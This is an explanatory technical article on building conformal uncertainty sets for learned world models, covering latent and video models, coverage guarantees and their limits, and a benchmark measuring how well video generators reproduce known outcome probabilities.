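# Uncertainty sets for generative world models over images and latent states

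## World models, and how conformal prediction builds a set

A world model is a learned model that predicts what an agent will observe next, given what it has observed so far and the action it takes. For a robot arm with a camera, the inputs are the last few images and a motor command, and the output is the next image or a compressed description of it. To look further ahead, engineers feed each prediction back into the model, which produces a sequence called a rollout. They use rollouts to compare actions before the robot takes any, or to train a controller without wearing out a real machine.

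All of these predictions are somewhat wrong, and most world models give no reliable estimate of the error. An uncertainty set replaces the single predicted outcome with all the outcomes the model's user considers possible. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses held-out data to choose the size of this set, so that it contains the true outcome with a probability the user picks beforehand. The method assumes very little about the model, but it needs a definition of "outcome", and world models differ considerably in what they predict.

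### What world models predict

The recurrent state-space model sits at the centre of Dreamer, a series of agents that learn control tasks from reward. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, which learned more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots, with one fixed configuration. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, still treat the design as a dominant one for control from images. At each time step $t$ it runs four main components, where $x_t$ is the image and $a_t$ the action:

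- a sequence model, which updates a running memory: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$
- an encoder, which turns the memory and the current image into a random code: $z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$
- a dynamics predictor, which outputs a distribution over the same code without the image: $\hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$
- a decoder, which redraws the image from memory and code: $\hat x_t \sim p(\hat x_t \mid h_t, z_t)$

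Two more small networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues. The pair $(h_t, z_t)$ is the latent state, the model's internal summary of what has happened so far. During a rollout no new images arrive, so the dynamics predictor supplies the codes instead of the encoder. In one demonstration, the model predicted 45 frames of a maze using only the five preceding images and a full list of actions.

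Training minimises a weighted sum over time steps:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_q \sum_t \big[\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} \,\big]$$

The prediction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the negative log-probability of the actual image, reward and continuation flag given the latent state. It falls as the decoder gets better at redrawing the input. The other two terms contain a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\text{KL}[q \,\|\, p] = \mathbb{E}_q[\ln q - \ln p]$, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as $q$ puts weight on codes that $p$ made improbable:

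$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\!\big(1,\ \text{KL}[\,\text{sg}(q) \,\|\, p\,]\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\!\big(1,\ \text{KL}[\,q \,\|\, \text{sg}(p)\,]\big)$$

Here $q$ is the encoder's distribution, $p$ is the dynamics predictor's, and sg (stop-gradient) marks a quantity that training holds constant. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ pulls the predictor towards the encoder, while $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$, with a tenth of the weight, pulls the encoder towards codes that are easy to predict. The floor of 1 nat (about 1.44 bits) switches off both terms once the divergence falls below it. Without the floor, training could drift to codes that are trivial to predict because they contain too little of the image. Dropping the floor and merging the two KL terms gives essentially the negative of a standard lower bound on the log-likelihood of the training data, which is the form Berger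 and colleagues use.

This loss has no term for physical quantities such as the distance between a gripper and a cup, so the latent state encodes that distance only to the extent that doing so lowers the loss.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, object that models trained on pixels spend effort on unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. Their model has no decoder and instead predicts features, the numbers that an encoder outputs for a piece of video. They trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and predicting the features of the hidden parts from the rest. Then they froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot video. It predicts the features of the next frame from past frames, actions and the position of the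 robot's hand. Robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed objects by using V-JEPA 2-AC to plan towards a picture of the goal, although neither laboratory had supplied training data.

The largest current model of this kind is RoboJEPA, with 8 billion parameters, which Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained on 23 public datasets from 12 robot platforms. It runs on a frozen encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, and computes

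$$\hat z_{t+1} = g_\theta(z_{\le t},\, a_{\le t},\, s_{\le t})$$

where $z$ stands for the encoder's features, $a$ for actions and $s$ for the robot's own joint or hand readings. For a rollout, the user appends $\hat z_{t+1}$ to the history as if it were a real encoding and applies $g_\theta$ again. The latent state here is large. Each patch of 16 by 16 pixels gets 1,664 numbers, so a single view of 256 by 256 pixels would come to about 426,000.

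RoboJEPA is also deterministic, so the same history and actions always give the same features, with no spread around them. Its training loss is the absolute difference between predicted and actual features. When several futures are possible, the prediction that minimises this loss is the median of each feature taken separately, and these medians together may not match any scene that could occur. For example, if a block could topple left or right, the best single prediction may match neither outcome.

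Feature predictors differ in where the encoder comes from. DINO-WM, like RoboJEPA, takes a frozen one, in its case the general-purpose image encoder DINOv2. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, learn encoder and predictor together from raw pixels, and this brings in a failure known as collapse. An encoder that maps every image to the same vector makes the next vector perfectly predictable, so the prediction error is zero and the model is useless. Their loss has two terms to prevent it:

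$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\text{SIGReg}(Z)$$

The regulariser SIGReg projects a batch of latent vectors $Z$ onto 1,024 random directions and penalises any departure from a normal distribution along each. A constant encoder therefore incurs a large penalty. The resulting model has 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) extends the approach by training the latent predictor jointly with an action generator. This raised the success rate on contact-rich planning tasks from 28.6% for earlier models of this type to 89.7%.

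Video generators that respond to actions produce the images themselves. Google DeepMind announced its current system, Genie 4, on 27 October 2026 (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, *Genie 4*, 2026), and eligible subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan got access on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026). A user describes a scene in text or supplies a picture, then moves through it and changes it while the model generates video and sound live. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists limits that matter for simulating a real robot. Details and even whole objects can drift or vanish during a session, the model cannot reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, and continuous interaction lasts about a minute. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) generates up to a minute of video along a camera path that the user specifies. An "action" in this family can be a sentence or a camera movement, as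 in these products, or a mouse and keyboard command, as in a game.

Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), has features of both latent models and video generators. It replaces the recurrent design with a transformer. A tokenizer (an encoder and decoder trained first, then frozen) compresses each frame, and the transformer generates the next compressed frame by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it in four passes, conditional on past frames and actions. An agent trained inside this model learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task of more than 20,000 successive mouse and keyboard actions, without playing the real game during training.

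Because generation starts from noise, two runs with identical inputs produce different futures. Each video is one sample from a distribution that the model does not output. A video's realism does not indicate how much probability the model assigns to other futures, or whether that probability is correct.

### Two kinds of error, and why to bound them

Berger and colleagues divide uncertainty into the usual two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment that no amount of data would remove, such as how a thrown die lands. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or imperfect learning. For example, a model trained without data on sponges will be bad at predicting how one deforms, and more data would help. A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several predictors (five, in their experiments) on the same data and measure how much they disagree. Where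 data are plentiful, the predictors should converge, even if they converge on a broad distribution.

In practice, it is hard to separate error caused by randomness in the world from error caused by the model's limitations. Zholus and colleagues fit a curve to RoboJEPA's prediction error as training compute grows, and the curve levels off at a constant that more compute does not remove. Randomness in the world could contribute to that constant, but so could information lost in the encoder, which stays fixed throughout, or information lost because each layer of the model attends to at most eight past time steps. Building a conformal set does not require separating these causes, since the set's size reflects total error on held-out cases.

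Such sets are useful in safety work because a proof about a robot's behaviour inside a world model applies to the real robot only if the gap between model and world has a bound, and only as far as that bound holds. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues made this kind of proof the aim of their 2024 proposal *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, in which a verifier certifies that an AI system meets a safety specification relative to a world model. For models learned from images, the error bound cannot be derived from first principles because the system's true state and dynamics are both unknown. In *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues instead use conformal prediction to estimate a bound on the latent error, then look for plans that stay safe for every error within it. Their guarantee is therefore probabilistic and depends on every assumption behind the calibration.

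### Split conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced conformal prediction in 1999. Nearly all work on world models uses split conformal prediction, a variant that requires less computation. *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (Dheur, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) describes it for vector outcomes. The user picks a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$, say 0.1, and proceeds as follows.

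1. Set aside $n$ calibration cases that played no part in training the model. Each pairs an input $x$ (past observations and an action) with the outcome $y$ that really followed.
2. Choose a nonconformity score $s(x, y)$, a number that is larger the worse the outcome agrees with the model's prediction.
3. Compute the score of every calibration case and sort the results.
4. Let $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up, and take the $k$-th smallest score as the threshold $\hat q$. If $k$ exceeds $n$, set $\hat q = \infty$.
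5. For a new input $x$, the conformal set is every outcome that scores no higher than the threshold: $C(x) = \{\, y : s(x, y) \le \hat q \,\}$.

If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, a condition explained below, then

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ \ge\ 1 - \alpha .$$

This property is called marginal coverage. When no two scores tie, the probability is exactly $k/(n+1)$, which exceeds the target $1 - \alpha$ by at most $1/(n+1)$.

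The score can be chosen to suit the model. For a deterministic feature predictor, the obvious choice is the distance between predicted and actual features, which makes the set a ball around the prediction. For a generator that only produces samples, Dheur and colleagues describe a score equal to the distance from the true outcome to the nearest of several samples. The set is then a union of balls, one around each sample. For a model that reports a probability density, the score can be the negative of the density. No one can list the members of a set in 426,000 dimensions, but checking whether a given vector belongs to it takes one evaluation of the score.

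An engineer who has 19 calibration cases for a feature predictor and wants 90% coverage would use $k = \lceil 20 \times 0.9 \rceil = 18$. If the three largest distances between predicted and actual features are 3.9, 4.2 and 9.5, the threshold is the 18th smallest distance, 4.2. The conformal set for any new prediction is the ball of radius 4.2 around it, and coverage is 18/20, exactly 90%. The set would be the same if the largest distance were 95 instead of 9.5, for example because the arm had dropped the cup. The 90% guarantee therefore doesn't limit how far the actual features can be from the set when they fall outside it, only how often that happens.

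The $n+1$ in the formula matters when data are scarce. With ten calibration cases, taking the ninth smallest score, which covers 90% of those cases, would give coverage of 9/11, or about 82%. The correct rule takes the tenth, which gives 10/11, or about 91%. With eight cases, $k$ is 9 but there are only eight scores, so the set has to contain everything. Ninety per cent coverage needs at least nine calibration cases, and 99% needs at least 99.

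The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. The calibration cases have scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$, and the new case's true outcome has score $S_{n+1}$. Training finished before calibration began, so the same fixed function produces all $n+1$ scores. Since the cases are exchangeable, the scores are too.

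Assume first that no scores tie, and let $R$ be the rank of $S_{n+1}$ among all $n+1$ scores. Every ordering is equally likely, so $R$ takes each value from 1 to $n+1$ with probability $1/(n+1)$. Now take $k \le n$ and compare $S_{n+1}$ with $\hat q$, the $k$-th smallest calibration score. If $R \le k$, at most $k-1$ calibration scores lie below $S_{n+1}$, so $\hat q$ lies above it and the set contains the true outcome. If $R > k$, at least $k$ calibration scores lie below $S_{n+1}$, so $\hat q$ does too and the set misses. The set therefore contains the truth exactly when $R \le k$, and

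$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) = P(R \le k) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ \ge\ 1 - \alpha .$$

If scores can tie, we break ties at random. The rank $R$ is then uniform, and $R \le k$ still implies $S_{n+1} \le \hat q$, so ties can only raise coverage. If $k > n$, the set contains every outcome, so the coverage guarantee holds trivially.

The argument does not assume that the model is accurate or that the score measures anything of interest. A bad world model gets 90% coverage just as a good one does, but with larger sets. The probability is an average over the draw of the calibration cases as well as over new situations. If the nineteen calibration cases were unusually easy, the threshold would be too low for every later prediction that used it. The theorem does not guarantee coverage within one particular kind of situation, a stronger property called conditional coverage.

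Exchangeability is the hardest assumption to satisfy in robotics. It would hold for calibration data made up of one transition from each of many independent episodes, all recorded under the same controller, if the new case were generated in the same way. But successive frames of a single episode depend on one another, and a planner that uses the conformal set to choose actions may steer the robot into situations that are rare in the calibration data. Nath and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the errors met during control are exchangeable with the calibration errors. To support this assumption, they calibrate on representative rollouts with randomly varied starting states and goals. This makes a mismatch less likely, but the proof does not cover what happens if the assumption fails.

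## What a coverage guarantee can be about

The coverage proof works for any kind of target, including an image, a vector, a physical fact or a probability distribution. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) states the theorem in this general form. People use the word "coverage" for all of these targets, but a guarantee about one may imply nothing about another.

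### Five kinds of coverage

Let $X$ be the input (past observations and an action), $Y$ the image that actually follows, and $E$ the encoder. Let $p_X$ be the true distribution over outcomes given $X$. The model generates samples $\hat Y_1, \dots, \hat Y_K$, and a checker $A$ returns 1 for an acceptable sample and 0 otherwise. $F$ is a physical fact, such as whether a cup falls. The set $C(X)$ contains a different kind of object in each row where it appears.

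| Name | Guarantee | What each calibration case needs |
|---|---|---|
| Image coverage | $P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1-\alpha$ | the input and the next image |
| Latent coverage | $P(E(Y) \in C(X)) \ge 1-\alpha$ | the input, the next image and a frozen encoder |
| Distribution coverage | $P(p_X \in C(X)) \ge 1-\alpha$ | the input and the whole distribution of outcomes |
| Sample coverage | $P(A(X, \hat Y_k) = 1 \text{ for some } k \le K) \ge 1-\alpha$ | the input and a checker |
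| Event coverage | $P(F \in C(X)) \ge 1-\alpha$ | the input and a label for the physical fact |

Ordinary robot recordings are enough for image and latent coverage. Event coverage also needs someone, or some sensor, to record whether the cup fell.

Distribution coverage is much more demanding. Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier calibrate on examples labelled with entire distributions. Their main data come from a language task in which several people labelled each example, and the distribution is the split between their answers. To get such labels, a roboticist would have to reset the same scene and repeat the same action many times. The resulting frequencies would only estimate $p_X$, and a set calibrated on estimates is guaranteed to cover a new estimate, which may differ from the true distribution.

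Sample coverage needs no record of what really happened. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) applies it to computer programs and mathematics problems, where a checker can run test cases or compare answers. The method calibrates the number of samples to draw, but drawing more helps only if the model can produce an acceptable one within the budget. On one mathematics benchmark, the language model GPT-4o-mini gave a correct answer within 25 attempts about 85% of the time. A user who tolerates less than 15% error must therefore let the method abstain on some problems.

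### An action with two equally likely results

Suppose a robot nudges a cup near the edge of a table, and the cup falls half the time. There are two possible next images, one with the cup on the table and one without it. The user wants 90% coverage.

For image coverage, the set has to contain both images, and it then always contains the true image. The set would be the same if the cup fell in 20% of cases, so it reveals little about the probability of a fall. Suppose the model generates a falling cup in only one video out of ten, and an engineer builds a set of distributions with fall probabilities between 5% and 15%. This set never contains the true distribution, so distribution coverage fails completely even though image coverage holds.

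Latent coverage can also mislead when the encoder discards the difference between outcomes. Suppose the cup is small and the encoder maps both images to the same vector. A latent set containing only that vector has 100% coverage and could not be smaller. But if a decoder turns the vector into a picture of a cup on the table, that picture is wrong half the time, and so is the conclusion that the cup stays.

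Suppose the model only generates videos in which the cup stays. A checker that accepts any physically possible video will accept the first sample, so sample coverage is 100% even though the samples show the real result only half the time. With a stricter checker that accepts only videos matching what happened, the model would fail half the time however many samples it drew. A model that generated both results equally often would need four samples to reach 90% coverage with this checker, since three samples include the right result with probability 87.5% and four with probability 93.75%.

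Event coverage can hold when image coverage fails, and vice versa. If a lamp flickers and none of the predicted images has the right brightness, the set {falls, stays} still contains the cup's actual outcome. If the cup is outside the camera's view, the model can predict the next image perfectly, but that image contains no information about whether the cup falls.

If the image determines the fact, so that $F = \varphi(Y)$ for a known function $\varphi$, an engineer can apply $\varphi$ to every image in the set, and the resulting set of facts has at least the coverage of the image set. The same works for a latent set if the latent state determines the fact, but this condition fails for facts about the cup when the encoder discards it.

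### Why single outcomes do not reveal probabilities

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved that without further assumptions, no number of recorded pushes can guarantee a narrow range for the probability of a fall when no exact input has positive probability of recurring. Any method that covers the true probability with 90% probability, whatever the data distribution, must also cover the outcome itself, coded as 0 or 1, with 90% probability.

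Two different worlds can produce the same data. In one, every push has a 50% chance of knocking a cup over. In the other, each exact starting position has a fixed result, and the cup falls from half of the positions, which are scattered with no pattern. If each position occurs only once in the data, no method can tell these worlds apart. In the second world the true probability is always 0 or 1, so an interval around 0.5 would always be wrong.

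Barber also gives a lower bound on the interval's average length. When the true probability is 0.5 everywhere and the target is 90% coverage, the bound is

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2 \times 0.5} = 0.9 .$$

The range from 0 to 1 has length 1, so the best such method does about as well as answering "anything from 0 to 1" nine times out of ten and giving no answer the tenth time. Collecting more data does not lower the bound. An engineer can avoid this bound by repeating inputs or by assuming that similar inputs have similar probabilities.

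### Marginal and conditional coverage

All five guarantees in the table are marginal, meaning that they average over inputs. If one push in ten happens near the table's edge, a set that is always wrong there and always right elsewhere has 90% marginal coverage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give a medical example: a doctor's 95% intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25, provided they are right often enough for older ones. Conditional coverage rules this out by requiring

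$$P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for almost every } x .$$

Vovk (2012) adapted a result of Lei and Wasserman in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* to prove that no useful method can guarantee this for every data distribution. When the outcome is a real number and the exact input has zero probability of recurring, a set with this guarantee must have infinite length with probability at least $1-\alpha$. When the outcome is one of several classes, the set must include each class with probability at least $1-\alpha$. At 90% coverage, "falls" would have to be in at least nine sets out of ten, even for a cup glued to the table.

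The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a method gives bounded sets too often in some region of inputs. Because no single input has positive probability, the region contains a smaller one that the training and calibration data will almost certainly miss. We can then change the distribution of outcomes inside the smaller region only, spreading them over an enormous range. The data almost certainly stay the same, so the method still tends to give bounded sets there, and these miss nearly all the new outcomes. This contradicts the guarantee, which must also hold for the changed distribution.

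This result concerns guarantees that hold without assumptions about the data distribution. Under smoothness assumptions, methods can approach conditional coverage as data accumulate, and Vovk notes that useful conditional sets exist if the data follow a Gaussian linear model. Neither assumption is easy to check for camera images.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could achieve a weaker guarantee, with coverage of $1-\alpha$ in every group of inputs that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the total. A trivial solution is to require marginal coverage of $1-\alpha\delta$. The overall miss rate is then at most $\alpha\delta$, so even if every miss falls in one group of share $\delta$, the miss rate there is at most $\alpha$. For 90% coverage in every group of at least 5%, the user needs 99.5% marginal coverage, which requires at least 199 calibration cases and usually gives very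 large sets. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can achieve an essentially shorter average length if its guarantee must hold for every possible group of that size.

Averaging over calibration data is a milder problem. Vovk showed that, for independent data, the coverage obtained with one particular calibration set is at least

$$1 - \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\eta$. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, an engineer can be 95% confident that coverage is above 86%. This is still an average over inputs.

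### Coverage by group or class

If the user names a few groups in advance, such as pushes near the edge and pushes in the middle of the table, the engineer can calibrate a separate threshold on the cases in each group, and the usual proof applies within each one. Vovk advises having at least about 100 calibration cases in a typical group.

The groups can also depend on the outcome, which gives class-conditional coverage. Vovk tested this using 4,601 emails and a target error rate of 5%. Ordinary calibration gave average error rates of 3.6% on genuine email and 9.1% on spam. With a separate threshold for each class, the rates were 5.1% and 5.2%.

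For safety, this can matter more than the marginal guarantee. If cups fall in 5% of pushes, a predictor that always answers "stays" has 95% event coverage. Class-conditional coverage requires

$$P\big(F \in C(X) \mid F = \text{falls}\big) \ge 1-\alpha ,$$

so the set must include "falls" in at least 90% of the cases where the cup does fall. The engineer then needs enough recorded falls to calibrate on. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that the procedure needs one threshold per class and is infeasible for continuous outcomes. Images and latent vectors would first have to be sorted into a manageable number of classes.

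The groups can also overlap. Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for every sufficiently large group that contains the new input, then use the largest of these thresholds. This gives useful sets only if the family of groups is simple relative to the amount of data. They measure simplicity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can split in every possible way, which is $d+1$ for balls in $d$-dimensional space. They proved that if the family is all balls and $d$ is at least $2n+1$, where $n$ is the total number of training and calibration points, no method whose guarantee needs only exchangeability can do better than the trivial method.

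The result matters for latent spaces because balls are a natural way to define "situations similar to this one". One RoboJEPA view has about 426,000 dimensions, so the limit would apply to any dataset of fewer than about 213,000 cases. The theorem assumes that inputs are spread continuously through the whole space, but encoded images may lie close to a much smaller surface within it. Even so, an engineer is better off choosing a few meaningful groups than asking for coverage around every latent state.

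Other methods replace groups with a chosen family of shifts in how often different inputs occur. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) gives coverage under every shift in the family, and predefined groups are a special case. More recent work still needs extra assumptions to get closer to full conditional coverage. One method in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) assumes that the nonconformity scores follow a mixture distribution. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) bounds coverage at individual inputs for any model, but its practical version assumes an estimator whose error has a known uniform bound.

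Coverage of the outcome can also follow from coverage of its distribution. In *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) consider an input for which outcome A has a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, B between 0.3 and 0.4, and C at most 0.1. If these ranges are correct, the set {A, B} has at least 90% coverage for that particular input. They call it unrealistic to assume correct ranges for every input, and their method for the general case calibrates on true distributions. For a video model, the practical question is how close its distribution is to the true one.

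### CaliBench: testing the probabilities of video models

Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *CaliBench*, avoid the problem of unknown probabilities by using scenes whose odds are known from theory. There are nine:

- two Galton boards, one photographed and one drawn, in which a ball falls through ten rows of pegs into one of 11 bins
- a ball at a fork, a person at a T-junction and a double pendulum, each with two equally likely results
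- a die, a playing card scored by suit, and a lottery machine with 20 balls
- a European roulette wheel scored by colour, with probability 18/37 each for red and black and 1/37 for green

For each scene, each model received one starting image and one text prompt and generated 32 videos that differed only in the random seed. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the outcome of each video three times, and the majority answer counted. Videos with unclear results, such as a die balanced on an edge or the appearance of a second ball, were marked unscorable.

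Sadeghi and colleagues report two numbers for each model and scene. Scorability is the share of the 32 videos with a readable outcome. Calibration error is the total variation distance between the observed frequencies $\hat p_i$ in those videos and the true probabilities $p_i$:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |\hat p_i - p_i| .$$

This is the share of probability the model puts in the wrong place. It is also one of the distances Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier suggest as a nonconformity score for distribution coverage, so a large value means a set around the model's distribution would have to be large.

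Even a perfect model would show some distance in 32 videos by chance, so Sadeghi and colleagues also ran a $\chi^2$ test. It compares observed counts $O_i$ with expected counts $E_i$ through $\sum_i (O_i - E_i)^2 / E_i$. Some expected counts (fewer than one green result in 32 spins, for example) were too small for the standard version of the test, so the team simulated 50,000 samples from the true distribution to estimate how often chance alone gives a value at least as large as the observed one. They then corrected for the number of tests.

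The table gives total variation distance, then scorability. An asterisk marks a significant deviation after correction, and a dash means three or fewer videos were scorable.

| Scene | WAN-2.7 | SeeDance | HappyHorse | Veo | Runway Gen-4.5 | Cosmos3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galton board, photographed | 0.71* / 0.69 | 0.27 / 0.59 | 0.58* / 0.88 | – / 0.03 | 0.37 / 0.56 | 0.50* / 0.19 |
| Galton board, drawn | 0.75* / 0.91 | 0.66* / 0.88 | 0.68* / 0.91 | 0.49 / 0.97 | 0.20* / 0.88 | – / 0.03 |
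| Ball at fork | 0.25* / 1.00 | 0.19 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.94 | 0.24* / 0.97 | 0.12 / 0.91 | 0.06 / 0.84 |
| Person at junction | 0.21* / 0.97 | 0.19 / 1.00 | 0.12 / 1.00 | 0.50* / 1.00 | 0.03 / 1.00 | 0.02 / 0.84 |
| Double pendulum | – / 0.00 | – / 0.06 | – / 0.00 | – / 0.03 | – / 0.00 | – / 0.09 |
| Die | 0.68* / 1.00 | 0.42* / 1.00 | 0.80* / 0.97 | 0.83* / 1.00 | 0.40* / 0.94 | 0.28* / 1.00 |
| Card suit | 0.58* / 0.56 | 0.50* / 0.91 | 0.50* / 0.38 | 0.50* / 0.34 | – / 0.03 | – / 0.03 |
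| Lottery | 0.69* / 0.88 | 0.40 / 0.75 | 0.95* / 0.78 | 0.90* / 0.59 | 0.50* / 0.62 | 0.70 / 0.22 |
| Roulette colour | 0.26* / 0.69 | 0.12* / 0.84 | 0.19 / 0.97 | 0.11 / 0.66 | 0.12 / 0.22 | 0.47* / 0.38 |

Of the 44 combinations with enough scorable videos to test, 28 deviated significantly, usually by generating a few outcomes far too often. Google's Veo 3.1 showed the die landing on the same face in all 32 videos and the person going the same way at the junction every time. Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 showed the same lottery number in every scorable video. A viewer who saw only one of these videos would have no reason to suspect a problem.

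No model was best in every scene. Sadeghi and colleagues combined both measures into a score that subtracts the distance expected from chance and counts unscorable videos as errors. A perfect model would score about 0. ByteDance's SeeDance-2.0 had the best score, 0.39, and Veo 3.1 had the worst, 0.65. The errors remained when they reran SeeDance-2.0 at a higher resolution and three of the models with longer videos.

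Two further experiments suggest where some of the bias comes from. The starting image of the die showed faces 1 and 5, and SeeDance-2.0 rolled a 1 in 56% of its videos and a 2 in only 3%. When the prompt asked for a 2, it produced a 2 in three of five attempts, so it could show that face but rarely did unprompted. HappyHorse-1.0 did no better than chance when asked for particular faces, so its bias may reflect an inability to generate the others.

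For Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super, the team also varied guidance, which controls how strongly generation follows the prompt. At the lowest guidance, the distance on the die fell to 0.17, small enough to be due to chance, but only 66% of the videos were scorable. At the highest, all the videos were scorable, but the distance rose to 0.51. Part of the model's miscalibration is therefore a side effect of high guidance, which also makes its videos look right.

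A significant result is evidence of miscalibration, but a miscalibrated model can still pass if the test has too little power to detect the error. With 32 scorable videos, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a distance of 0.24 in the two-outcome scenes, and the corresponding distance for the Galton boards is 0.49. A model that made our cup fall 30% of the time instead of 50%, a distance of 0.20, would often pass. Cosmos3-Super passed the lottery test with a distance of 0.70 because only seven of its videos were scorable. Even if all seven had shown different numbers, the distance would have been 0.65.

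Unscorable videos add more uncertainty, since the distance excludes them. Sadeghi and colleagues recalculated the scores for the four scenes with many unscorable videos, assigning the missing outcomes as favourably as possible. Every model's overall score stayed above the range expected from chance, but the lowest fell to 0.08 and the ranking changed. Errors in reading the outcomes matter less. Human labels matched Gemini's on 152 of 162 videos, though on only 15 of the 18 card videos.

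These results are hard to apply to robots. The models continued an image according to a text prompt, so the benchmark did not test how outcome probabilities change with a motor command. It also scored only final outcomes, and a model could match those frequencies while generating impossible motion before them. Because the team picked nine scenes for their known odds, the measured distances are not exchangeable with the errors a robot's world model would make in a kitchen. An engineer could not use them to calibrate a set of distributions for that setting.

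## Sets for generated images and video

Engineers can choose among many nonconformity scores to get image coverage. The score they choose determines which images are in the set and whether the model must supply a density, samples, or an invertible network.

### An interval for every pixel

The simplest set gives each pixel its own range. In the method of *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging* (2022), a network outputs a predicted image $\hat f(x)$ along with rough lower and upper widths, $\tilde l(x)$ and $\tilde u(x)$. Calibration then finds a single factor $\lambda$ such that the intervals

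$$\big[\hat f_j(x) - \lambda\,\tilde l_j(x),\ \ \hat f_j(x) + \lambda\,\tilde u_j(x)\big]$$

contain the desired fraction of the pixels $j$ in held-out images. Together the intervals form a box with one side per pixel. A user can display the widths as a second image, which makes this set unusually easy to read.

The guarantee applies to the share of pixels covered, which is much weaker than guaranteeing that the whole image is covered. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 numbers. If each number had a 90% chance of falling in its interval, independently of the others, the whole image would lie in the box with probability $0.9^{3072}$, about $10^{-141}$. In real images the misses cluster, which can be worse for safety. A cup that takes up 1% of the picture can be wrong in every pixel while the other 99% is covered.

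To cover the whole image, an engineer can use the largest scaled pixel error as the score, $s(x,y) = \max_j |y_j - \hat f_j(x)| / w_j(x)$, where $w_j$ is the rough width for pixel $j$. The box then has ordinary image coverage, but it ignores how pixels depend on one another. If a cup may or may not be at some spot, each pixel there needs an interval from the cup's colour to the background's. The box therefore contains the picture with the cup, the picture without it, and every patchwork of the two.

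### Density thresholds

If a model provides a probability density $\hat f(y \mid x)$, the set can follow the model's own distribution. DR-CP, one of the methods that Dheur and colleagues compare, uses the score $s(x,y) = -\hat f(y \mid x)$. Its set contains every image with a density of at least $-\hat q$ and can have separate pieces, one for each likely outcome. If the model's density is exactly right, the set's average volume approaches the smallest possible as the amount of calibration data grows.

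DR-CP's weakness is that it uses the same density threshold for every input. When many futures are possible, the density may be below the threshold everywhere, which leaves the set empty. This happened in a two-dimensional toy example by Dheur and colleagues at target coverages of 20% and 40%.

C-HDR replaces the density with its rank among the model's own samples:

$$s(x,y) = P\big(\hat f(\hat Y \mid x) \ge \hat f(y \mid x)\big), \qquad \hat Y \sim \text{model}.$$

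A score of 0.95 means that 95% of the model's samples have a density at least as high as the true outcome's. If the model's distribution were correct, this score would be uniform between 0 and 1 for every input, so a single threshold would give each input the right coverage. Estimating the score takes many samples per input. Both methods also require evaluating the model's density, but diffusion models generally supply only samples.

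### Balls around generated samples

*Probabilistic Conformal Prediction Using Conditional Random Samples* (2022) introduced the nearest-sample score, under the name PCP. It works with any generator. For $L$ samples $\tilde y^{(1)}, \dots, \tilde y^{(L)}$, the score is

$$s_{\text{PCP}}(x,y) = \min_{l \le L} \|y - \tilde y^{(l)}\|_2 .$$

If some samples show the cup on the table and others show it gone, the $L$ balls of radius $\hat q$ can include both kinds of image but exclude blends of the two.

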